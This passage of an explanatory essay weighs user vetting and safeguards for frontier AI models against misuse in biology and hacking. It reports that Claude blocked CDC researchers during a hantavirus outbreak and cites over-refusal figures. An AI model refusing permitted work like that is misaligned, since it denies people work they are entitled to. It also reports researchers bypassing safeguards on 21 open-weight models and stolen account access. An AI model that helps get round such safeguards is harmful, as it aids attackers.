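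Some of the older biology experiments probably now apply to open-weight models too, because these models have had time to catch up with the closed models tested. An open-weight model that matches closed models from early 2026 at hacking can probably match those from mid-2025 on biology questions. If so, the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured are now available without effective safeguards, and so are models equivalent to those that failed to help more of Active Site's novices complete its core tasks.

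Safeguards on open-weight models offer little lasting protection. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI bypassed the safeguards on all 21 popular open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Removing safeguards can make a model perform somewhat worse, so the modified model may be less useful than its original benchmark scores suggest.

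Size is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Even if each took up only half a byte, they would fill the memory of more than 40 top-end gaming graphics cards. Few individuals have that much hardware at home. But somebody else could run a stripped version and sell access to it, and the customer would then need only an account. The Combating Terrorism Center's article therefore argues that size is a matter of logistics, not a safety feature.

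There is little sign so far that violent extremists use unrestricted models. In September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 collections of files promoting such models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but Kitson reports that it found no evidence of extremist organisations using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. In the chat logs that Cisco Talos examined, criminal hackers mostly used closed models. These findings suggest that ordinary accounts are still more convenient, more capable or both. They could also mean that investigators rarely see what people do with a model on their own computers.

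### Why check users at all?

The main argument for vetting is that a filter can't distinguish a defender from an attacker who sends the same request. Dangerous users are also so rare that most of the people a filter stops will be harmless. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a model about biology intends harm, and a filter stops 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would stop about 1,000 harmless people for each attacker. A developer can loosen the filter for everyone, which also helps the attacker, or only for people who prove who they are.

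Vetting can also give defenders a head start. If open-weight models trail restricted ones by six months, a vetted security team has about that long to find and fix flaws before unvetted attackers have similar tools. The fixes continue to work after that, provided that people install them. A delay of this length helps less against biological threats, because a new vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment usually takes longer to prepare and cannot remove a weakness in the human body the way a software update removes a flaw.

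Vetting has less benefit if open-weight models improve quickly or if ordinary accounts provide most of the help that restricted ones do. GAO's results suggest that ordinary accounts provided much of that help for simple attacks in early 2026. The refusals SecureBio recorded suggest that ordinary accounts with the newest safeguards provide far less of it for specialised biology, where the possible damage is greatest. The case for vetting is therefore stronger for advanced biology and hacking than for questions about guns or knives.

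Much of the burden of safeguards falls on honest users. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, although they were doing the sort of work that safeguards are supposed to protect. A verification programme can prevent such blocks for people who enrolled beforehand, but an outbreak may not leave others time to apply. Anthropic's decision to cut its biology blocks by 85% implies that it considered many of the earlier ones unnecessary.

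Vetted access is harder to get for people who don't belong to an institution. Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos, which leaves out independent researchers who look for software flaws and volunteers who maintain free programs that thousands of companies use. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, but someone with no employer, published work or professional references, such as a teenager learning about security, may have trouble showing that they are trustworthy.

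Money is a separate barrier, and OpenAI has done more to address this one. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This could help a small hospital or water company with no budget for AI, but it doesn't help a capable individual outside such organisations.

Excluding small organisations is unfair and can also weaken security. If only large organisations can use the best defensive tools, attackers may turn to smaller ones. The criminal who broke into more than 600 firewalls already moved on whenever a target was well protected. A wider programme reduces this problem but gives more people access that they could misuse or lose to someone else. If one account in 100 fell into the wrong hands each year (an invented rate), there would be one or two such cases a year with 150 accounts and about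 50 with 5,000.

Account theft is a real danger. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access to Claude for a month. A vetted account would be more useful to a thief because its safeguards are looser. The Verge described Anthropic's early programme for selected partners as "not entirely watertight". Developers can reduce the damage by continuing to monitor approved users, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber, but an intruder is hard to notice if their requests resemble the real owner's.

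Checks on identity and employment also reveal little about intent. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was a government scientist whom the authorities had already vetted. One of the Hunan undergraduates in Anthropic's report had interned at a security company, which would make him look like a plausible applicant. Asking applicants about their purpose helps only if they tell the truth or the developer can compare their answers with what they later do.

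Vetting still gives an attacker who hopes to escape arrest a good reason not to apply, because a vetted user's name is attached to every request. That reason is much weaker for an attacker who expects to die. The rarity of skilled attackers may protect the public more than the checks do, but a developer that approves thousands of people will have to rely on monitoring how they use the model.
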